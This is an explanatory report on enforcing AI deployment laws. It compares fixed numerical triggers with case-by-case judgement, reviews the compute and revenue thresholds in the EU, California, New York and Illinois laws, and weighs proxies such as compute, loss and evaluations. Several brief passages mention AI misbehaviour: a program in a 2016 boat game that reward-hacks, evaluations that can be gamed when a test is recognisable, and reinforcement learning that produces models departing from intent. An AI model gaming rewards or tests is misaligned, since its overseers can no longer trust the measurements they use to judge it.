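# Fixed numerical triggers and case-by-case judgement in enforcing rules on AI deployment

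## What enforcement has to decide about a deployed AI system

Rules on AI deployment govern which AI systems a company may offer to other people, and on what conditions. Enforcement begins when a company breaks those rules, or when its system turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Someone then has to decide whether to send a warning, impose a fine, limit what the system may do or take it off the market. A legislature can settle much of this beforehand by setting a numerical threshold and a consequence that follows automatically from crossing it. It can also leave the decision to an official who weighs the facts of each case. Bank supervisors and pollution inspectors have used both methods for decades, usually in combination, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States now face the same choice for AI.

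### Deployment, frontier models and how to measure them

An AI model is the trained program, and a system is the product that a company builds around it, such as a chatbot with its filters and user accounts. Deploying a model roughly means letting other people use it. More exactly, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) counts a frontier model as deployed once its developer lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that lets only its own engineers use a model has therefore not deployed it, but large developers must still send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such internal use.

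A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. That description is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would take about four months to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any further training the developer does on the finished model.

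An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might send the model a thousand requests for help with a weapon and count the useful answers. Like training compute, the result is a number, but it measures the model itself rather than how the developer made it.

### Rules, standards, triggers and discretion

A rule is fully specified before anyone acts. Examples include a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and the duty in all three states to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new frontier model.

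A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content only when somebody applies it. SB 53 sets a standard by banning "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Nobody can know exactly which optimistic sentence in a safety report goes too far until a court decides.

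A fixed trigger is a numerical rule with a stated consequence. Under many points systems, a driver who collects a set number of penalty points loses the licence. An AI equivalent might provide that a model comes off the market, until its developer repairs it, once it gives usable answers to more than 1 percent of a fixed set of weapons requests. (The example is invented.)

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose whether to act and how severely. A police officer who catches a driver doing 60 in a 50 zone can often either write a ticket or give a warning. New York's attorney general will have the same kind of freedom when a large developer reports an accident late, because the statute provides that the attorney general "may" sue.

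The speeding example also shows why it helps to keep these terms separate. A legislature chooses how to write a duty separately from what follows a breach, so it can set an exact speed limit and still leave what happens to a speeding driver almost entirely to judgement.

### From a notice to a withdrawal

The possible consequences, from mildest to most severe, are these:

- A notice: an official tells the company in writing what is wrong, and perhaps by when to fix it.
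- A corrective plan: the company commits itself to specific repairs, with dates, and the official checks them.
- A fine: the company pays, but the system can stay in use.
- A restriction: the system stays available with fewer functions, fewer users or closer supervision.
- A suspension: the company takes the system out of use until it meets some condition.
- A withdrawal: the system leaves the market with no promise of return.

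Legislatures, regulators and courts have different powers over a deployed AI system. A legislature can ban or restrict a whole class of systems by statute and set the penalties, but it usually leaves individual companies to others. A regulator can usually send notices and negotiate corrective plans, but it needs a power granted by the legislature to do anything more severe. A court can award a civil penalty, and it can order a company to restrict or stop a deployment if a plaintiff shows legal grounds for it.

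The company can do everything on the list except fine itself, and it can generally act fastest because it runs the servers. But if it has published the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), other people hold copies, and neither the company nor a court can reliably get them all back.

### The entry thresholds in four laws

The 10^26 figure is an entry threshold that determines whom the law covers, though it is easy to mistake for a fixed trigger. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations acquires duties under SB 53, but nothing happens to the model. Similarly, a lorry above a certain weight may need a special operating licence, which brings paperwork and inspections but doesn't take the lorry off the road.

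The three state laws have a second entry threshold, based on revenue. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

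The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and so falls under stricter duties. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut this presumption. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold belongs in this class. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues list the resulting duties, which include notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

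Only the European and Californian laws are in force as of December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Entry threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who decides |
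|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (presumption), or a Commission decision | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; incident report within 15 days. Large developers: safety framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general sues, court rules |
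| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As California, but incident report within 72 hours. Large developers: also a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement | Attorney general and court; a state office for the daily penalty |
| Illinois Act | Same as California | As New York, but with a yearly statement and a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Attorney general and court; the state emergency agency for the daily penalty |

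These laws leave out many AI deployments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer. A hospital that uses another company's model to sort its patients therefore has no obligations under the RAISE Act, even though it has deployed AI in the everyday sense. The penalty clauses cover even fewer companies, because in all three states the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. A firm with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents but does not face those penalties if it fails to.

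The sums are also small for the companies. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that barely counts as large. The daily penalty for not filing comes to $365,000 over a year. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

### Does any number lead automatically to suspension?

None of the four laws automatically suspends a model on the basis of a measured number. California's SB 53 contains no power to suspend a model at all. Its sanction is a civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and which only the attorney general can seek. A developer violates the act by failing to publish a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had published the required documents,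 followed its framework and reported on time. Other law would still apply, because the act leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

New York and Illinois come a little closer to setting a condition on deployment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers from deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same ban. But the statement covers matters such as the company's name, owners and contact persons, and does not include test results. If a company fails to file, the responsible agency must give notice and hold a hearing before it "may" charge the daily $1,000.

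The Illinois audit is the most likely place to find a trigger, because an outside auditor determines whether the developer has complied. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit. Skipping it is a violation. After a bad audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the attorney general may use the findings in a case, but the audit itself does not trigger any consequence for the model.

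In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply. These are the strongest powers in the table. The Commission uses them under a standard, when it considers them necessary and appropriate, and crossing 10^25 operations does not trigger them.

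The 2025 version of New York's bill, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared with other state proposals, would have barred releases that posed certain risks. That ban would also have been a standard, but the legislature dropped it when it rewrote the act in 2026.

Supporters of the state laws regard this restraint as deliberate. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three states in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for SB 53: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, government bodies check it, and legislators learn enough to write better policy later. The argument is reasonable, but it covers how to gather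 evidence, not what an official should do when the evidence shows that a model already in use is dangerous.

The state laws do offer one route to a fixed trigger. Each requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company could commit in its framework to suspending any model that scores above a certain figure, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke that commitment. But the company would choose the figure, and the state still could not switch the model off under these acts.

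### Four tests of an enforcement decision

Any enforcement method must first be accurate, applying consequences to dangerous deployments and leaving harmless ones alone. A trigger can fire on a safe system, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire on an unsafe one, which is a missed case. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it lets harmful conduct through. An official who judges case by case can make both mistakes too.

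Predictability means that a company can work out beforehand what will happen to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that developers can estimate training compute before the training run starts, so a trigger based on compute is predictable, whatever its merits as a measure of danger. California's legislature evidently cared about predictability, since it requires the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions each year, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

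Consistent enforcement treats two companies in the same position the same way, whichever official handles the case. A penalty that depends on "severity", up to a maximum of $1 million, gives officials a lot of discretion. They could lawfully fine one company $50,000 for a late incident report and another $900,000 for a very similar one.

The speed of enforcement depends on how much time passes between the first sign of danger and the consequence. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general then has to decide whether there was a violation and whether to sue, and a court has to rule. The law does not require the developer to withdraw the model at any point in that process.

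## Estimating whether a rule or a standard costs less

A method that makes enforcement predictable can also make it less accurate, so a legislature needs a way to weigh predictability against accuracy. Economists who study law do this by comparing the total cost, in money, of a rule and a standard. Each total includes the costs of writing the norm, working out what it requires, applying it and getting some cases wrong. Later writers usually start from the version of this comparison in Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

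### Who pays to find out what the law requires

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules from standards only by when their content is decided, not by how detailed they are. For example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the chemical was hazardous.

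Somebody has to study the chemical under either law. With the list, the government does so once, in advance, and anyone can look up the answer. With the standard, a factory owner who wants to comply has to hire a chemist and a lawyer to predict how a court would rule. If the case goes to court anyway, the judge also needs expert evidence, and the next factory may have to repeat the work.

A rule therefore usually costs more to write, and a standard usually costs more to predict and apply. Which one costs less overall depends mainly on how often the question comes up. Drivers choose a speed every day, so researching speed limits in advance makes sense for a legislature. Research on a situation that arises once in twenty years is probably wasted, and the legislature would have to repeat it for every other rare situation, including the ones that never happen.

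A count of how often a law is applied should include more than court cases. A factory owner who checks a list of banned chemicals and keeps one of them out of the river has used the rule, even if no official hears about it. In AI, a developer's lawyers apply the law each time they review a planned release, and there may be many such reviews for every time a regulator steps in.

People are also more likely to obey a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. When finding out is expensive, Kaplow explains, people who would gain little from an activity tend to give it up, and those who would gain a lot tend to take the risk. Only the people in between pay for advice. A vague ban on "dangerous" AI deployments could therefore deter a small company from releasing a harmless product without stopping a large developer from releasing a lucrative, risky one.

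### A worked example

The point at which a rule starts to pay off follows from a simple formula:

*Break-even number of cases = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)*

Suppose an agency has to decide when to suspend chatbots that help people make weapons. (All figures are illustrative.) A rule costs $6 million to write, because officials must choose a test, try it on many models and settle on a number they can defend. Applying it costs $50,000 per case, roughly the price of running the test. A standard such as "unreasonable danger to the public" costs only $1 million to write, but applying it costs $450,000 per case for experts, lawyers and hearings. The rule costs $5 million more to write but saves $400,000 per case, so it is cheaper overall if the agency handles at least 13 cases.

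This assumes that the rule and the standard get the same number of cases right. Suppose instead that the rule's mistakes cost $0.30 million more per case than the standard's, because the rule suspends some harmless chatbots and misses some dangerous ones. The saving then shrinks to $0.10 million per case, and the break-even point moves to 50 cases.

| Number of cases | Rule, no extra mistakes | Rule, with extra mistakes | Standard |
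|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.5m | $9.5m | $5.5m |
| 20 | $7m | $13m | $10m |
| 50 | $8.5m | $23.5m | $23.5m |
| 100 | $11m | $41m | $46m |

A rule also has to last long enough to reach its break-even point. If the agency handles ten cases a year and has to rewrite the rule every two years because new models make the old test useless, each version covers only 20 cases. At that number, the standard costs $3 million less if the extra mistakes are counted, though the rule would still cost less if they were left out.

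Later versions of the rule do even worse if the standard's wording can stay as it is. The agency then spends another $6 million on the rule and nothing on the standard, so each new version needs 60 cases to pay for itself. (A rewrite may of course be cheaper than the original, if officials can reuse most of the work.)

The cost of mistakes is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it can easily change whether the rule or the standard costs less. If the agency knew only that the rule's extra mistakes cost between $0.10 million and $0.35 million per case, the rule could break even at anywhere from 17 to 100 cases. At $0.40 million or more per case, it would never break even.

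For frontier models the range could be much wider. If using the rule instead of the standard raised the chance of a billion-dollar accident by 0.1 percentage points in each case, the rule's expected cost would rise by $1 million per case, more than twice what it saves in legal and expert fees. If officials applying the standard were more likely to miss the danger by the same margin, the $1 million would count against the standard instead. A legislature can still use the formula to see which facts it needs, but it shouldn't expect a reliable estimate where rare disasters account for most of the total.

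### How precise the wording should be

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) had already attributed many of these mistakes to lawmakers' inability to foresee every situation that a precise rule will cover. The paper treats precision as a matter of degree that a legislature can choose. More precision makes disputes cheaper to resolve and deters people more reliably, but it takes more research and negotiation and makes over-inclusion and under-inclusion worse. A legislature should stop adding precision when the drawbacks of adding more would outweigh the benefits.

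*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates the problem with a US regulation that barred anyone who had turned 60 from piloting a commercial airliner. The rule was easy to understand and apply, but it grounded many safe pilots and may have left some unsafe younger ones flying. The regulator could instead have barred anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". That standard would have been closer to the regulation's purpose, but examiners would have disagreed about what it meant. The regulator could also have published tables combining factors such as age, flying experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The tables might have sorted pilots accurately, but they would have been laborious to use.

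Diver calls a norm transparent if its words have a clear and agreed meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. Drafters usually have to give up some of one quality to gain more of another. An AI regulator would face much the same trade-off in choosing between a single test score, a ban on unreasonable danger, and a long table of scores, users and safeguards.

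An examiner applying vague wording may misjudge what counts as an unreasonable risk, just as the age-60 rule may draw the line in the wrong place. The $0.30 million in the example is therefore the cost of the rule's mistakes minus the cost of the officials' mistakes, and it can be negative. If the officials' mistakes cost $0.10 million more per case than the rule's, the rule saves $0.50 million per case and breaks even after ten cases.

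Kaplow also points out that rules can be subtler than standards, though people often assume the opposite. Tax codes and safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked how much tax a person should pay, and a judge in a small case does not look at every fact that might matter. An agency can therefore reduce a rule's mistakes by adding detail, such as different limits for chemistry and biology questions.

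Kaplow argues that extra detail may not be worth the money when companies know their own products well but the government finds it expensive to check them. The government has to verify the finer distinctions in every case, even where they made no difference to what the company did. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well, since a developer knows far more about its model than any agency does.

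### Why duties are usually more precise than penalties

Criminal codes tend to define offences exactly and leave the sentence largely to the judge. Diver found the same pattern in regulation and thought it made economic sense. Everyone the law covers has to understand a duty, while only a few officials have to choose a penalty, and only after finding a violation. The right penalty also depends on more things, such as what the violator gained and how likely officials were to catch it, so any simple schedule of penalties will be too low for some violators and too high for others. Some regulators also believed that vague penalties deter better when the actual sums are modest.

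Diver also expected looser wording for licences. An official who grants a licence is predicting what the applicant will do, which is hard to reduce to a simple test, and a wrong refusal may cost the applicant years of earnings. Kaplow likewise notes that accuracy in an individual decision is worth more when the decision directly controls future conduct, as an injunction or a licence does.

Suspending an AI model is more like a licensing decision than a fine for past conduct. This line of theory therefore supports looser criteria for suspension than for, say, the deadline for reporting an incident. The theory covers speed less fully, though a crude test that stops a dangerous model the same day may be more useful than a hearing that reaches the right answer after six months.

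The argument also weakens as the number of cases grows. Diver studied how four federal agencies set civil penalties, and the one with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the most transparent penalty standard. An agency with a large and scattered staff needs exact instructions to control its inspectors. An AI regulator that handled thousands of late reports a year would probably want fixed penalties for them, even if it judged every suspension individually.

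Legislators have their own reason to prefer vague wording, since they can vote for "unreasonable risk" without agreeing on a number. Diver notes that agreement gets harder to reach as more people with different values take part. By contrast, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has generally urged agencies to spell out their policies, including the securities regulator, the immigration service and the parole commission. An agency with years of cases behind it can follow that advice more easily than a new one.

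### Do rules favour one side?

Some legal theorists doubt that comparing costs can settle the choice between rules and standards. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argued that disputes over this choice reflect a deeper conflict of values. He connected rules with individualism, the view that people should look after their own interests within known limits, and standards with altruism, the view that people owe each other some consideration. In contract law, for instance, an individualist judge tends to enforce a deal as signed, while an altruist judge is more willing to ask whether it was fair.

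Kennedy illustrated the practical trade-off with a law that treats everyone under 21 as too immature to make a binding contract. The law will restrict some mature people and fail to protect some immature adults. A legislature that adopts the rule accepts this arbitrariness because it thinks officials would be more arbitrary if they judged each person's maturity.

Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, was more sceptical of the whole debate. He divided a legal directive into a trigger (the fact that sets it off) and a response (what then happens), either of which can be firm or flexible. A fixed fine for noise above a certain number of decibels is firm in both. Lawyers defend firm or flexible versions with stock arguments that come in matching pairs. For example, a clear line deters people because they know where it is, but it also lets them see how close they can safely go. A vague line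 makes people keep their distance, but some will give up harmless activities too.

Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, examined the US Supreme Court. That year, a joint opinion by three justices replaced the fixed trimester scheme for abortion law with a test of whether a restriction placed an "undue burden" on women. Sullivan showed that supporters of rules and supporters of standards could both appeal to fairness, efficiency, liberty and democracy. Justices with different politics have preferred firm rules, including Hugo Black, who defended free speech in near-absolute terms, and the conservative Antonin Scalia.

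Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, gave a more practical list of the strengths and weaknesses of rules. Rules take little effort to apply once they exist, and they spare people from depending on an official's mood. But circumstances change faster than rules do, and precise wording helps people cause the same harm in a way that is technically legal. Rules can also lead people to use discretion covertly, as when jurors acquit a guilty defendant because they find the mandatory sentence too harsh. Sunstein concluded that neither rules nor case-by-case judgement is better in general and that the choice depends on the setting.

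The cost comparison is still worth making despite these criticisms. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, accepts that the choice is "largely ad hoc" but still recommends minimising the total of direct costs and mistakes. The critics do show how easily someone can find a respectable argument for the form that suits them. A developer may argue for clear thresholds when the proposed number is generous and for flexible judgement when it is strict. A legislature can respond by asking for estimates of how many cases there will be, how long the rule will last and how often it will go wrong.

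### Standards harden and rules soften

The break-even formula uses a constant cost per case. In practice, judges and officials who apply a standard explain their decisions, and later ones follow them. After enough decisions about "unreasonable danger", everyone may know that the term covers a chatbot that gives complete instructions for making nerve gas. The standard has partly become a rule without being amended. Kaplow accepts that what matters is how much people actually know in advance, whatever the statute's wording. If everyone expects the court to rely on a certain government study, the law already works much like a rule that incorporates the study.

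In the worked example, suppose that after the first ten cases, earlier decisions reduce the standard's cost from $0.45 million to $0.15 million per case. The first ten cases cost a total of $5.5 million under the standard and $6.5 million under the rule, excluding the cost of any extra mistakes. Each further case costs $0.10 million less under the rule, so the rule takes ten more cases to catch up, and the break-even point moves from 12.5 to 20 cases. Starting with a standard also lets the agency see some real cases before it commits to a number.

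This works only if the early cases produce usable precedents. Kennedy warned that decisions under a standard can be so closely tied to their own facts that they have little value for the next case. Companies may also settle before a court explains anything. With few large developers and new models arriving constantly, a precedent about last year's chatbot may not help much with this year's. Companies that act before the first decision still have to guess what the standard requires.

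Rules can also drift towards standards when regulators allow exceptions. If the aviation regulator lets exceptionally fit pilots fly past 60, it has to define "exceptionally fit", and Diver shows that every option brings back a problem. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A test such as lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying. Deciding each request individually may take about as much work as applying a standard from the start. Regulators cannot always refuse to hear such requests, either. In 1969 a federal appeals court ordered the US communications regulator to consider requests for waivers from its radio rules, and said that inflexible rules with no waiver procedure raised legal difficulties.

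If companies ask for an exception in half of all cases and each request costs $0.45 million to decide, the rule's average cost rises from $0.05 million to $0.275 million per case, and the break-even point rises from 12.5 to about 29 cases. Good exceptions also prevent some mistakes, so the net loss may be smaller, but a rule with many exceptions saves less than it would if applied as written.

Clermont describes a softening that bears more directly on suspensions. A temporary restraining order is an emergency court order that stops someone from acting until the judge can hold a hearing. In theory the judge asks a yes-or-no question, whether the applicant would otherwise suffer "irreparable harm", but in practice that test has merged into the broader one for preliminary injunctions, which last until trial. The broader test started as four separate yes-or-no conditions, but many courts then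 began to weigh them against each other on a sliding scale.

Clermont would replace all this with a comparison of expected costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous and would cause $50 million of harm before trial. Leaving it in use has an expected cost of $5 million. If suspending a harmless model would cost $2 million, the expected cost of suspension is 90 percent of that, or $1.8 million, so the judge should suspend the model. The method is still a standard, since somebody has to estimate the 10 percent, but it requires the judge to state the basis for the decision.

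The injunction cases are only moderate evidence about numerical triggers, because "irreparable harm" was never a number. The age-60 rule for pilots held up much better. It dates from 1959, and Diver found its wording almost unchanged in 1982. In 2007 Congress raised the age to 65 but kept a fixed limit. A numerical limit seems able to last for decades if the regulator refuses individual exceptions, though some good pilots will lose their jobs as a result.

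### Applying the theory to frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to how governments should regulate frontier developers. It uses the term "principles" for what the literature calls standards. A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. In another of the paper's examples, a rule would require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the better-rated ones. Such a rule would be easy to enforce, but it could force companies to keep using a method after a safer one became available.

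Schuett and colleagues ask how detailed each requirement should be, at most, and who should supply the detail. Detail is useful only if someone knows what good practice looks like. The legislature doesn't have to supply all of it. It could write a general duty and leave the rest to an agency, or let developers propose their own measures and have the agency check them.

The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices. Four concern the model: tying safeguards to its capabilities, testing it for dangerous abilities, controlling the data that goes into it, and preventing misuse. Four concern the company's conduct: protecting the model's weights from theft, sharing information with the government, receiving reports of vulnerabilities, and prioritising research on AI risks. The last is marking AI-generated material so that people can identify it.

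The right degree of detail can differ between requirements and change over time, so a government doesn't have to choose one for the whole law. A reporting deadline, for example, doesn't depend on unsettled science, so New York could set it at 72 hours. But to write a test for dangerous biological knowledge into law, a legislature would have to decide which questions to ask, how much help to give the model and which answers count as dangerous.

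Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles but write some requirements as rules from the beginning. They say regulators and independent third parties should closely supervise how developers carry out the principles, and that governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. They think the law should probably move towards rules as knowledge improves.

This advice rests on seven assumptions, most of which fit easily into the cost comparison:

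- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new. A detailed rule would then be expensive to write, often wrong and soon out of date.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better safety practices, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That makes it cheaper to let companies propose the details.
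- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, so the main private cost of a standard is bearable.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.

The last two assumptions create a problem for the proposal. A company whose interests differ from the public's may read "safe and secure" in whatever way is cheapest, and a regulator without expertise may not notice. The supervision that Schuett and colleagues want is meant to prevent this, but it requires the expertise they say regulators lack. Until governments have hired and trained enough people, officials' mistakes could do enough harm to make a crude rule the better choice for some requirements. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if someone rejects their assumptions.

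Whether the assumption about uncertainty holds also depends on the company's revenue. A developer with billions in revenue can pay lawyers to interpret a principle, but a frontier developer with $50 million may struggle to do so. The three state laws partly account for this by exempting smaller developers from the safety framework requirement.

Those laws follow the first recommendation fairly closely, since they let large developers write the details of their own frameworks. They do much less about supervision. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028.

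## Choosing a measurement that can carry a consequence

The cost comparison assumed that officials could find a test worth writing into a rule. In practice AI regulators have to choose between several imperfect measurements. Before a legislature attaches a fine or a suspension to one of them, it should check five requirements:

- The measurement tracks the harm, so that a higher number means more danger to the public.
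- It moves early enough for somebody to act. Bank capital often fails here, because a bank usually records its losses long after it made the bad loans.
- An outsider can check it without relying on the company's word.
- It is hard to game, meaning that a company can't easily improve the number while leaving the danger as it was.
- It stays valid as the technology changes.

A car's speed does well on all five criteria. Faster cars hit harder, a police officer can measure the speed before anyone crashes, and a driver can't lower the reading without slowing down. Nobody has found a measurement of AI that does nearly as well.

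How strictly the requirements apply depends on the consequence. A number used only to decide which companies must file a report can be fairly crude, because a false alarm just creates some paperwork, but a number used to take a product away from millions of users has to be much better.

| Measurement | Tracks the harm? | Early enough? | Can an outsider check it? | Hard to game? | Stays valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
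| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, even before training | Mostly | Fairly | No |
| Capability evaluations | Better | Yes, before release | Only with access to the model | Not if the test is recognisable | Only with new tests |
| Severity scores for safeguard failures | Closely, for misuse | After release, but possibly before an attack | Partly, since experts must agree | Depends on who does the scoring | Mostly |
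| Counts of reported incidents | Directly | Often too late | Only the incidents that come to light | No, if reports bring penalties | Fairly well |

### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the fullest early case for using training compute. At the time, a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The paper relied on scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers had found between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused.

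A developer can also calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning any trade secrets. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model.

Even so, Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely. A government could require some precautions on the basis of compute, but it should be able to lift them if closer tests showed they were unnecessary. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the thresholds on the same terms and calls it "foolish" to use compute alone to decide whether a company may deploy a model.

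Since then compute has also become a worse filter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A later clarification confirmed that this count includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

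The three state laws don't treat a model below that figure as a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer would not have to issue a transparency report for it, though a company that has also trained a larger model would keep its other duties. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of these models.

One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would then need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to get similar capabilities from far less compute.

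Training compute also leaves out the computing a company does when people use the model. A model can try a problem many times, or reason about it for longer, and reach answers it would miss on a quick attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it does much more work on each question. None of the European, American and British threshold regimes Ansari reviewed counts this work.

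Lawmakers have tried to draft rules that avoid this problem. An early version of SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the legislature later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The early version would have continued to cover equally capable models as training became more efficient, but the final one covered only models that were both large and expensive, so it would have missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

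### Would loss be a better measure than compute?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Loss measures what training achieved rather than the resources it used, so training more efficiently would no longer keep a model under the limit.

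Kaplan welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) sets out with figures. The main one is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have hit a limit on loss sooner, even though it was less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149.

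Loss can also improve without a matching gain in capability scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss improved four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Capability scores did not speed up to match. Some of these comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data.

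Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily adjust its training to make its reported loss look worse without weakening the model. A trigger that limits pretraining could also increase the danger it was meant to control, because it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

### Governance misspecification

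*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), names a problem that is affecting compute thresholds. Legislators often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually correlates with it. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy fails to serve that purpose, either from the start or because circumstances have changed. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.

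The closest historical case also involved counting operations. In the 1990s the US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second (MTOPS). The 1991 limit was 195 MTOPS. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the government had to keep raising the limit:

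| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

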